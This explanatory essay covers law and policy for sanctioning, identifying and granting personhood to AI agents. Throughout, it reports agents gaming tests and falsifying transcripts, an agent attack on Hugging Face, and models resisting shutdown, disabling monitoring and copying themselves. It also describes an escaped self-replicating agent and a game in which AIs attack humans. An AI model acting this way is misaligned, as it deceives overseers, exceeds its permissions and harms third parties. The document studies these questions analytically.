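| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
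| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

The notice clearly affected two models but failed with DeepSeek and Qwen, even though both had registered it. When DeepSeek cheated, it considered whether someone would find out in 18 percent of cases without the notice and 53 percent with it, and Qwen's figures rose similarly. One Qwen agent reasoned that a human auditor would understand why it had "fixed" the test. Expecting to be discovered is evidently not enough to deter an agent that also expects to be able to justify itself.

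A clear rule worked better than the threat of an audit. Ozer and Nti's original instructions told agents both to follow the specification and to pass every test, but the two conflicted. When they added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and that agents should report the conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Much of the earlier cheating may therefore have come from uncertainty about which instruction mattered more. However, the tasks were simple, and Ozer and Nti added this condition after the main experiment.

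*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) reports that opportunities and available excuses affected rule-breaking more consistently than pressure did across seven models. In 18 of 21 comparisons, models took a risky route more often when the normal one had failed permanently than when they only had to wait. The normal route had also failed permanently for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since many of their tasks were impossible. But some of them recognised that the company was outside their assignment and attacked it anyway, so understanding a rule does not always stop an agent from breaking it.

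Those agents did respond to one threat. They expected an automated scorer to reject any answer obtained by cheating, which would have denied them the result they were pursuing, so they withheld the answers they had computed. But they did not return to solving the tasks honestly. Most seem to have wanted to find out how the scorer worked, and some practised falsifying their transcripts. In terms of the deterrence condition, they tried to reduce the probability of the sanction instead of giving up the gain.

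### How a sanction differs from a penalty in training

Developers constantly penalize AI systems during training, and the penalties work. A program scores a model's outputs, and the training process adjusts the model's weights so that low-scoring outputs become less likely. The success of this method does not prove that punishment deters AI.

A training penalty changes the system, whereas a sanction gives an unchanged system a reason to behave differently. A speeding fine makes speeding more expensive but leaves the driver as fond of speed as before. Training is more like an operation that makes the driver less inclined to speed. A training penalty can work even if the model doesn't know the rule, foresee the penalty or care about it. However, penalties in training can also teach a system to conceal misconduct instead of avoiding it.

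Anchor's 54 sanctions reduced its points and added to the text it read, but did not change the Grok model that produced its decisions. If the researchers had used each sanction to retrain the model, Anchor might well have become more peaceful. That would have confirmed that training works, but not that the threat of losing points deters a model.

Developers could combine the two by training a model to take legal sanctions into account. The result would be close to the machine that Nerantzi and Sartor describe, and legislators could influence it by changing the size of a fine. But it might treat every law as a price, as Gemini 3 Flash did with the purchasing rule. A hospital would not want an agent that opened patients' records whenever the information was worth more than the expected fine. Giving an AI system its own assets would not remove the need for such training, because the threat of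 losing them would deter the system only if it tried to keep them.

The difference also affects whom the law should address. A sanction on a model can work only if it uses something the model already responds to, which varies between models and can change with a sentence in the prompt. Changing what a model responds to requires retraining it, and a court can order the developer to do that.

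## Which AI to hold responsible when systems can be copied

A court that orders a developer to retrain a model can identify the developer by its name, address and registration number. A sanction on an AI system needs an equally definite target. The authorities have to identify the offender, then find the same offender again when they collect the fine or enforce the ban. This is possible with people because each person has one body, which cannot be copied. A driver who loses their licence, for example, can still be recognised by their face if they drive again.

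An AI system has no permanent body. One model can run as thousands of instances at once. Its operator can copy an instance with or without its memory, merge it with another, rewrite its instructions, or end it in moments. If a system breaks a rule, the operator might replace its weights, instructions and memory in turn over a few months, until nothing is left of the original system. A single task may also pass through several companies' systems.

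The roughly 700 agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack could count as one offender or as 700. Some spoiled their own tasks so that others could learn from the result, which suggests a shared goal. But one agent vetoed another's plan, and a few declined to take part. OpenAI did not have to settle the question, because it could shut down the whole family of research models.

### One fraud among a thousand instances

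Suppose a travel agency uses 1,000 instances of one model to sell holidays by chat. The instances have the same weights and instructions, which include a sales target. One instance tells a customer that a full hotel has rooms, takes a $5,000 deposit and books nothing. The law could sanction the instance, the model, the agency's account with the model's supplier, or the agency itself.

| Target | What the sanction does | Where it falls short |
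|---|---|---|
| The instance | Stops that copy | The copy has probably ended already, and its replacement will behave the same way |
| The model | Stops or changes every copy | It also affects the other 999 instances, and perhaps a hospital that uses the same model to book appointments |
| The account | Cuts off all the agency's instances | The agency may be able to open another account under a different name |
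| The owner | Costs money to a party that still exists and can change the instructions | The victim has to find the owner, and the owner has to be able to pay |

An instance that commits fraud may differ from the other copies only by chance, because models choose their words partly at random. If an agency runs 1,000 instances and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of committing fraud on a given day, it should expect an average of one fraud a day, with at least one on about 63 percent of days. Deleting the guilty instance and starting another copy would change neither figure.

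Sanctioning the model makes sense if its training caused the fraud, but not if the sales target did. A court can sanction the owner without knowing which one caused it. The owner then has a reason to find out, and can try to recover its losses from the developer if the training was the cause. This makes the owner the best target in most cases. The choice is harder when the owner took every reasonable precaution, has no money, or cannot be found.

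### The argument of *How to Count AIs*

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law will need two kinds of identity for AI. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human responsible for the system. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agent itself, as a unit with stable and coherent goals, so that the law can sanction it.

An invented case set in 2030 illustrates the problem. Someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, sends out a group of cheap open-source agents, and coordinates with the household's smart speaker. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

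Thin identity would show who ran that agent. Arbel and colleagues give four steps to show why the law also needs thick identity:

1. AI agents make many decisions that no human reviews, and their goals differ from what their developers and users intended.
2. Holding only humans liable will therefore leave some harm undeterred. If a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage, the law punishes the employee, who knew the plan and could have stopped at no cost. Walmart may have had no way to know.
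3. An agent that pursues a goal will change its behaviour if a sanction makes the goal harder to reach.
4. The sanction has to fall on whatever has the goal.

They explain the last step with imaginary twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does something wrong, the authorities blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If the twins are happy as long as either succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes while Betty carries on. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

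Nobody knows which case describes the copies of a model. In tests, Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told models that they were about to be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt added that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues, who cite these tests, think this suggests that some models care about their copies. But the added sentence may only have made the shutdown seem more important, as a threat in a prompt can hint at what the user wants.

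The third step is also uncertain, because models differed widely in how they responded to penalties in the experiments on deterrence.

### How an A-corp would work

They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, so that the law would not have to count AI systems. Humans would own the A-corp and disclose their ownership, and AI systems would run it. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

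An AI manager would control the A-corp with a private key, a secret code that produces signatures others can check but cannot forge. The manager could issue tokens that give other systems limited powers. One instance might be able to read network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank would check that the token covered the payment without needing to know whether today's instance was the same as yesterday's. The signatures would also leave a trail from each action back to the A-corp and its owner.

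If the travel agency ran its sales through an A-corp, the fraudulent booking would carry the A-corp's signature. The customer could sue the A-corp and collect from its assets. It would be no defence that one instance had exceeded its authority, because the law would recognise no agent smaller than the A-corp.

Arbel and colleagues would normally limit an A-corp owner's loss to what the owner had invested, as with an ordinary company. Courts could make the owner pay personally if, for example, the owner had underfunded the A-corp or used it to hide a fraud. Owners would remain liable for their own negligence.

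So far this provides only thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to emerge because AI systems need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and the A-corp would own both. Its manager would therefore share control only with systems whose goals matched its own. If the manager wants to book a flight to Istanbul and a second instance wants to book one to Copenhagen, the manager might let the second instance research taxis to the airport but not spend money. A manager that trusted the wrong system would lose the A-corp's assets, which it needs to keep running. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with coherent goals.

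The part of the proposal that ties actions to owners is more convincing. It works even if the AI systems care about nothing, because the owner loses money when the A-corp pays damages. The rest depends on AI managers having goals that outlast a single task and on the owner leaving money in the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who disliked the AI's goals could withdraw the assets and close the A-corp, which would leave the AI little to protect. Competition also favours A-corps that make money, including those that break the law without being caught.

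Signatures also work better for contracts than for break-ins. An A-corp would need its signature to book a hotel room, but an agent can enter a server with a stolen password without signing anything. Investigators might still trace the intruder through something it had signed for, such as a server it had rented.

### Putting A-corps into practice

A national register would list each A-corp, its owners and the public codes needed to check its signatures. Web browsers already make a similar check in a fraction of a second when they open a secure website. The register could also show what each agent was allowed to do, so a purchase over its spending limit would be declined, as a card payment would be.

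Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would register their AI agents voluntarily. A pedestrian doesn't choose which AI-driven car hits them, so they can't insist on a registered one. Dishonest agents could present false credentials, money launderers prefer anonymous customers, and some honest businesses would rather not ask for credentials. They therefore argue that the law should eventually require AI agents to register before taking significant actions in public, and require businesses to check that they have. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. The rules could start in areas such as finance, health care and driving. People acting for themselves would face no new checks.

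Delaware, where many American companies are registered, has proposed something similar. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC) that an AI agent would manage from day to day. The AIC would keep a log of its activities and have a single member, a person or a company, that must fund it adequately. The member would have to pay the AIC's debts only if it failed to fund the AIC or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. A committee would decide which AICs could join the 30-month trial, and officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the private side of the project. Argentina's Congress was considering a bill for AI-run companies in August, according to Hadfield, Hendrycks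 and Wu (2026).

Arbel and colleagues respond to the charge that they treat machines as human by saying that they use words like "want" only to describe behaviour. A penalty has to make an agent's goal harder to reach, and the agent has to adjust, but it doesn't have to feel fear or pain. They note that even bacteria swim towards food and away from poison. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks sanctions require consciousness. But a bacterium responds to the chemicals around it, whereas an AI manager would have to connect what it does today with a lawsuit next year. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model does so reliably.

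### Zucca's economic analysis

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that victims would often bear the cost when AI entities with limited liability cause harm, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026).

New AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can limit its liability by splitting its assets among many of them. Suppose an owner has 1,000 agents and $10 million, and one agent does $1 million of harm. If a single company holds everything, the victim recovers the full amount. If each agent has its own company with $10,000, the victim recovers 1 percent. A law requiring every company to hold at least $100,000 would not help much, because the owner could put ten agents in each company and the victim would still recover only 10 percent.

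Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage such splitting. They also argue that it would get in the way of business, and note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But as the example shows, an owner does not need millions of companies. Human businesses have also split themselves up this way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. One cab injured a pedestrian, and the state's highest court held that the companies' lack of funds alone did not entitle him to sue the owner personally. AI would make such splitting cheaper. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports a similar warning from two researchers.

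The second reason is that many entities may run on the same model. Suppose each of 1,000 companies has a 1 percent chance per year of doing $100,000 of harm. If the accidents are independent, the total averages $1 million a year, and a shared fund of $2 million would nearly always cover it. If one defect in the model causes all the accidents, the average is the same, but in a bad year the total is $100 million and the fund covers 2 percent of it. Ordinary software failed this way in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers.

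Only the developer can fix a defect in the model. A $500,000 repair that removes a 1 percent chance of $100 million in harm is worth making, since it prevents $1 million of expected harm. But a developer that would pay only 5 percent of the damages saves just $50,000 in expected damages by making it.

Zucca compares this to securitization, in which a bank makes loans and sells most of the risk to investors. The developer resembles the bank, and the victims resemble investors who lose money once a first layer of funds runs out, except that the victims never agreed to the risk and cannot price it. Banks often have to keep at least 5 percent of the risk of the loans they sell. Zucca concludes that developers would have to bear nearly all the losses that deployers cannot pay, and all the harm from their own defects if nobody can observe their safety work.

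Ordinary capital rules could miss the worst failures. Insurers in the European Union have to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 years. A shared failure with a 1 in 250 chance per year could fall outside that requirement. A developer that made the failure ten times less likely would then get no reward under the rule, because the required capital would stay the same.

Zucca proposes three remedies. Courts should add up liability across all the entities that one party controls. Developers should be liable for harm caused by defects in their models and hold capital to pay for it. Regulators should judge capital rules by whether they encourage care as well as whether they keep entities solvent.

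These remedies would repair the A-corp rather than rule it out. Arbel and colleagues already want courts to be strict with owners who manipulate the corporate form, and would consider unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. Under Delaware's plan, an owner could still divide risky work among several companies if the committee checked only whether each one had enough money. Zucca's first remedy, adding up liability across those companies, would solve this, but it requires a reliable register of owners to show who controls each company.

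### Agents with no traceable owner

The models involved in the intrusions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed in 2026 belonged to known companies. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) argues that California could sue OpenAI because the agents were OpenAI's, and that this approach would fail for an agent that nobody owns.

Lopez imagines an agent called Lucy. Someone starts it in a laboratory or on a teenager's laptop and gives it internet access and a cryptocurrency wallet. Lucy then creates a second wallet that only it controls, copies itself to a rented server, and perhaps makes more copies. Lopez acknowledges that nobody has documented such a system, but sees no technical barrier to one.

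If a laboratory had carelessly let Lucy escape, a victim could still sue the laboratory, much as the keeper of a tiger remains liable after it gets out. But the victim could not recover damages if nobody could discover who started Lucy, or if that person had taken reasonable care. Both are more likely when thousands of people run a freely available model on their own computers.

An ownerless agent would also need somewhere to run. AI Rights Institute's *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* proposes liability for people who supply computing power to malicious systems, supported by a way to track each system's reputation. A company that rents out servers can be identified and has assets, so this liability would give victims someone to sue and give the company a reason to check its customers. It would not help against an agent running on stolen computing power. The institute, which Lopez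 founded, is building its own reputation tracker.

Another way to control agents is to limit their access to payment systems and freeze accounts linked to rogue agents, as Hadfield and colleagues suggest. But an agent shut out of banks could turn to cryptocurrencies, where payments are hard to reverse and nobody has to prove who they are. Hadfield and colleagues propose that developers train models to refuse cryptocurrency transactions unless a human explicitly asks for them. That might restrain a well-trained model that escaped by accident, but a criminal could retrain a freely available model to make those transactions anyway.

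### What names and registers can do

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, took on the Agent Name Service in November 2026. The service builds on the Domain Name System, which translates domain names into computer addresses. It ties an agent's name to a domain and uses the kind of certificate that websites use to prove their identity. A public log and monitoring make unauthorised changes to the records easier to detect.

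A customer could use the service to check that an agent claiming to represent a bank belonged to whoever controls the bank's domain. This would help against impostors, but it wouldn't show whether the agent was safe, whether its owner could pay damages, or how many instances were acting under one name. A domain also doesn't always lead to a person, since people can register one with false details.

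CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* notes competing proposals based on domain names and the domain industry's commercial interest in them. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, contributed to the Agent Name Service, and the company's chief strategy and legal officer argued publicly for it in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026).

Hadfield and colleagues describe a design, from a workshop in August, that would tie agents more closely to people. Before receiving an identifier, an agent would have to register with a third party and name the person or company responsible for it. The identifier would work like a number plate, which means little to other drivers but lets the police find the owner. Businesses could ignore it for a small purchase and ask for more information before a large transfer. The system would also have to record which agents were copied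 from which, and cover agents that exist for anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years.

Such a register would answer the thin identity question while protecting the owner's privacy. Its designers think it could begin without new legislation, but a voluntary scheme would mostly identify agents whose owners had nothing to hide. Number plates work because the police can stop a car without one. Banks and companies that rent out servers could enforce registration online by refusing to serve unregistered agents. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose AI-run companies in *The Rights Monster* but also want AI systems to be registered, so a register has support on both sides of the dispute over A-corps.

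No register would have reliably identified the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials, so the access records could have pointed to the account holders instead. Confirming whose agents they were required a search of OpenAI's own files.

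## Legal personhood for AI systems

In an A-corp, as in the company that Delaware has proposed, the AI system only manages the company, which is the legal person and has owners. Some scholars would go further and let an AI system own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. A victim could then sue the system and collect damages from the system's own money. Opponents fear that this would mostly help developers, who could tell victims to sue the machine instead.

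### Moral status and legal personhood

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, unlike kicking a car, which wrongs only the owner. Legal personhood doesn't follow moral status closely, since companies have it and dogs don't. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with human guardians to act for it.

Legal personhood is also a bundle of rights and duties that legislators can grant separately. The table simplifies rules that vary between countries.

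| | Adult citizen | Young child | Company | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can own property | Yes | Yes, though an adult usually manages it | Yes | No |
| Can make binding contracts | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | Not in its own name |
| Can sue and be sued | Yes | Through an adult | Yes | No |
| Can commit a crime | Yes | No | In many countries | No |
| Can vote | Yes | No | No | No |

Legislators could let an AI system hold a bank account without letting it vote. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* uses the term "thin" personhood for the narrow set of rights that companies and rivers have.

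The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood* that people may soon build AI systems that might or might not deserve the same moral consideration as humans. Giving them full rights could mean sacrificing human interests for systems that have no interests of their own, while refusing could mean gravely mistreating them. A case for letting AI systems own property doesn't have to resolve this dilemma if it rests only on the benefits to humans.

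One such benefit is accountability, because a court can't make an AI system pay damages unless the system has some rights. A court can't collect from a system that owns nothing. The system can own something only if others have to respect its property, and it can earn money only if its customers have to pay.

In 1992, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum explored legal personhood for AI by asking whether an AI could serve as a trustee, for example by managing a child's inheritance. A trustee has to hold the property and compensate the child for any mismanagement. Solum considered companies as a precedent but rejected it because companies still seem to depend on the rights and property of humans (*Tool or Colleague?* recounts the argument).

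### Salib and Goldstein's game

The most detailed argument for AI rights is that they could help prevent a war between humans and advanced AI systems. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that each side would have reason to attack first, and that trade could change this.

Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns AI systems that have goals that conflict with human goals, can anticipate what humans will do, and are strong enough that they might win a fight with humans but might also lose. They think current systems are too weak to qualify, since people can turn them off.

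The game has two players, "humans" and "AIs", and each can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. For AIs, it means stopping humans from pursuing their own goals. In each cell of the table, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans' payoff.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
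| AIs attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Whatever humans do, the AIs do better by attacking than by ignoring them. Attacking gets the AIs 1,000 instead of nothing if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans ignore them. The same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if they had left each other alone, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

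Threatening the AIs with fines or deletion would not help, because they already expect humans to destroy them. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose humans may make the AIs work but may not delete them, so that an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000. But this result depends on the exact payoffs. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make the AIs obey, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AIs. AIs that humans ignore have reason to attack. Humans could also withdraw the right later, since they give something up by granting it.

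Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and both sides would gain. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack.

The trades have to be small because courts can enforce only small promises. If the owner of the computers refused to provide the computing time, the AI could sue for damages. A promise not to destroy the other side would be worthless, because breaking it might leave no court to enforce it.

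For the contracts to be useful, the AIs would also need to own what they earned and be able to sue anyone who deliberately damaged or destroyed them. AIs with property would have something to lose, so a court could fine them for fraud or bar them from a market, with small penalties for small violations. Salib and Goldstein therefore see these rights as a precondition for sanctions. They oppose rights to self-improvement, reproduction and broad privacy, which could make AIs more dangerous, and take no firm position on political rights.

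### Whether the bargain would hold

The game assumes that AIs have lasting goals. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies in which models learned that developers would replace them with a model that had different goals. Some tried to switch off their monitoring or copy themselves to another server. But in one of these studies the models got their goals from their instructions, and such a goal may not outlast the task. An AI that cares only about its current task has no reason to value future trades. In the experiments on sanctions, a sentence in the prompt could also change how a model responded to a penalty.

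Attack also might not be the default. According to *Consider granting AIs freedom*, AI systems too weak to take over the world would be more likely to escape or seek legal freedom than to start a violent revolution. That could be a reason to offer them freedom, but it means the game leaves out an important choice.

Salib and Goldstein's argument requires trade to have no fixed end, because a player that knows which trade is the last has less reason to keep the peace. They do not discount future gains, and say that doing so would generally only increase the number of trades needed. This is true only if the discount is small. Suppose each trade has a 0.1 percent chance of being the last. The parties can then expect 1,000 trades, worth a total of 3,000 to each, and attacking pays better. The chance has to be below 0.06 percent for trade to pay better. These figures are only illustrative, and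 trade could pay better at a higher risk if each trade were worth more. But AI developers often replace a model within months.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that war remains possible even if trade would bring both sides more, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. The bargain therefore requires trust, though less of it when the gains from trade are larger. If trade will bring each side 5,001, a side that sees more than about a 0.1 percent chance of an attack should attack first. If trade will bring each side 10,000, it should keep trading unless that chance is above 83 percent. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant AIs rights early, while they are still weak, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

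A much stronger party might still want to trade. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She hires an accountant for $300 because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better. But if it is short of something that people need to live, such as energy, it would gain more by taking the energy and letting the people die.

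As AIs grow more powerful, humans would also have to offer them a larger share of resources to avoid war. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so an even, peaceful split is better for both. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90 percent, they could expect 72 percent from fighting, and humans would have to settle for 28 percent or less to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI would not keep the bargain if it were strong enough to win with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade.

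To prevent this, they would forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. Humans would also keep some way to hurt the AIs, such as a system that could cripple advanced chip production. A regulator would have to detect violations by AIs that might be better at hiding them than the regulator is at finding them.

The bargain could also make ordinary safety work harder. If the models that OpenAI shut down after the attack on Hugging Face could have sued over their loss of freedom, OpenAI might have needed a legal justification for each shutdown. Salib and Goldstein expect people to override AI rights after a disaster, but a careful developer would want to act earlier, on a warning such as the misuse of the server in May.

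### Artificial persons as liability shields

In *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accept that legislators could make AI systems legal persons, since personhood is a legal fiction that legislators can shape as they like. They argue against doing so because the people behind a system could use its personhood to escape liability, and because the system might violate people's rights and no one could hold it accountable.

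The collapse of the International Tin Council shows how legal personhood can shield those behind an entity from its debts. Governments set up the council to stabilise the price of tin. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued the member governments, but in 1989 Britain's highest court held that the council was a separate legal person and its members did not have to pay its debts.

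An AI system could have the same role as the council. Suppose a delivery company makes its navigation system a legal person and gives it $50,000. The system sends a van down a closed road, and the van injures a cyclist whose treatment costs $2 million. The company says that the system chose the route. If the cyclist wins against the system, the cyclist can recover only 2.5 percent of the cost, while the company keeps its profits. A larger minimum fund would help only until the harm exceeded it, as with the divided companies that Zucca describes.

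Supporters can reply that the law could keep the company liable as well, so a victim would have two defendants and be no worse off. This answers the objection if courts apply the rule strictly, but it also removes much of the need to make the system liable. If the company has to pay whenever the system cannot, the victim could have sued the company in the first place. The system's separate liability matters most when no solvent company is responsible for it, as with an ownerless agent. But such an agent may not have registered or kept money where a court can find it.

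Other critics focus on what companies have done with their rights. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, considers corporate rights a better analogy for robot rights than human rights are, and blames corporate rights for weakening the rights of workers, consumers and voters. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) argues that rich people have used corporate personhood to gain privileges and avoid accountability. But corporate personhood also gives victims a defendant that can pay damages. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI without finding out which engineer made which mistake.

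### *The Rights Monster*

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, make the broadest case against AI personhood. They distinguish the natural personhood of human beings from the juristic personhood of organisations. The idea of a juristic person is often credited to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote around 1250 that a monastery could have certain rights. Because a monastery had no soul, its rights were different in kind from a human being's.

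Hoel and Aguirre think natural personhood requires a particular kind of consciousness, in which one subject lasts over time and has good and bad experiences, such as joy and pain. They argue that the design of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. Even if a network were conscious, they write, it would lack this kind of consciousness, partly because advanced systems increasingly work as swarms. If 1,000 instances each run for an hour and then end, it is hard to say who would hold a lifelong right to liberty.

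The claim about neural networks is less certain than the claim about swarms, because scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. In *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, Naaman and Pasquale (2026) go further, arguing that no test can settle the matter without human interpretation. They see the current concern about AI consciousness as a proxy for a larger campaign to give AI moral and legal protection.

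A lack of consciousness is a good reason to deny AI systems the rights that protect people from suffering, but not the rights to make contracts and own property, which companies also have. Hoel and Aguirre argue against granting even these, because almost any rights would lead to more. AI systems are easier to see as human than companies are, and they can argue for their own rights. If they ever gained the vote, they could outnumber human voters by copying themselves.

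Running companies would give AI systems a shortcut to legal rights. *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (Hoel, 2026) concludes that an AI running a company would inherit the many rights companies have accumulated over the centuries. In the United States, for example, companies may spend money to influence elections. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to buy political influence, but an AI that managed an American company could buy it with the company's money, and the Constitution protects much of that spending.

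"Inherit" is somewhat too strong, because the rights would still belong to the company. Human managers also spend company money on politics, and the owners can dismiss them. The danger is greater if no human can dismiss the AI manager, for example if one AI-run company owns another. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom the Future of Life Institute quotes, fears "corporations without humans" that lobby politicians and sue people. Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons control all AI systems, which would prevent such corporations.

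The risk that granting AI systems a few legal rights would lead to their gaining more is harder to assess. Companies have been legal persons for centuries and still can't vote or marry, so a limited set of rights can stay limited. But a company acts only through people, who have lives outside it and sometimes refuse to do what the company requires. An AI-run company could pursue more rights without involving any such person.

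Hoel writes that AI rights inherently mean a loss of control, because rights exist to free their holders from control. Salib and Goldstein want rights for AIs that humans can't reliably control anyway, so the two sides disagree largely about whether humans can keep control. If they can, granting AIs property and contract rights gives away power for little benefit. If they can't, refusing those rights may leave AIs with no peaceful way to get what they want. Salib and Goldstein think early rights would do little harm because people could still control weak systems, but Hoel and Aguirre expect those systems to use the rights to gain more.

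Hoel and Aguirre also want developers to use "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. People could then deny AI systems personhood without worrying about mistreating them. Unlike Suleyman, who wants AI that doesn't seem conscious, they are concerned with whether it actually is. Following their proposal would require knowing which designs produce consciousness, and scientists disagree about that.

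### *Operational Agency*

Courts may be able to examine what an AI system did without making it a legal person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) compares this to how Roman law dealt with business done by slaves, who were not legal persons. A slave could trade with a fund the master provided. A creditor could sue the master for up to the value of the fund, or for the full debt if the master had ordered the deal.

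In their main example, a user asks an AI called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The victim can't sue any of the agents. The user gave a lawful instruction and didn't know about the copying, and the developer says its product has many legitimate uses.

Mukherjee and Chang propose that the court examine three features of the system as evidence about the people behind it. The last column shows their test applied to the Hugging Face attack.

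| What the court examines | What it stands in for | Evidence from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| How the system pursues a goal | Intent | Agents sought a passing score for days and found new methods when blocked |
| What the system predicts | Foresight | Some agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their assignment |
| How its safeguards work | Reasonable care | OpenAI had left off some safeguards, and its monitors did not cover the tests |

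The court would then draw a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, and use it to divide responsibility among the developer, anyone who modified the model, the deployer and the user. In CreatorBot's case, the graph would show whether the copying began with the user's request, a company's settings or how the developer trained the model. Mukherjee and Chang apply the method to five kinds of case, including a self-driving car crash and price-fixing by algorithms.

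The evidence about safeguards is the most useful because people chose the safeguards. If CreatorBot had no check for copyrighted material, the victim can ask why its developer left one out. The evidence about goals is weaker. Agents' persistent attempts to enter Hugging Face's servers reveal something about how OpenAI trained them, but they don't show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a break-in.

The method therefore works better for negligence than for crimes that require intent. Some victims would also go uncompensated, since a careful developer would not be at fault and the system could not pay. But the developer would remain free to shut the system down, and companies would not gain a new legal person to shift liability onto.

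### Laws and proposals on AI personhood

The European Parliament came closest to endorsing AI personhood. In February 2017 it asked the European Commission to consider a long-term legal status for the most sophisticated robots, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. In 2018, more than 150 experts in fields including robotics and law signed an open letter against the idea. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in October 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

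In July 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised the idea again in a discussion paper on AI. The paper describes cases in which an autonomous system causes harm and no person is liable, and discusses legal personality as a possible but radical response. It also notes the risk that developers would use the system to avoid liability themselves. The commission made no recommendation and suggested that current systems might not be advanced enough to justify the change.

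Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to recognise AI as a person, and also excludes other things, including plants, the weather and astronomical objects. At least four states had such bans by 2026, according to Hoel and Aguirre.

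Legislators in Ohio introduced a more detailed bill, House Bill 469, in September 2025. It would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property, marrying, or serving as a company's director or manager. Owners and users would be responsible for harm their AI systems caused. The bill went to a House committee and will lapse if it has not passed when the legislative session ends on 31 December 2026.

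Denying AI systems personhood does not necessarily stop them from running a company, which is itself a legal person. Idaho's law does not address who may manage a company, so an AI system could exercise a company's rights there without having any of its own. American states generally let companies from other states do business. If Delaware creates its AI-run company, that company could probably operate in a state that denies AI personhood, unless the state also had a rule like Ohio's ban on AI managers.

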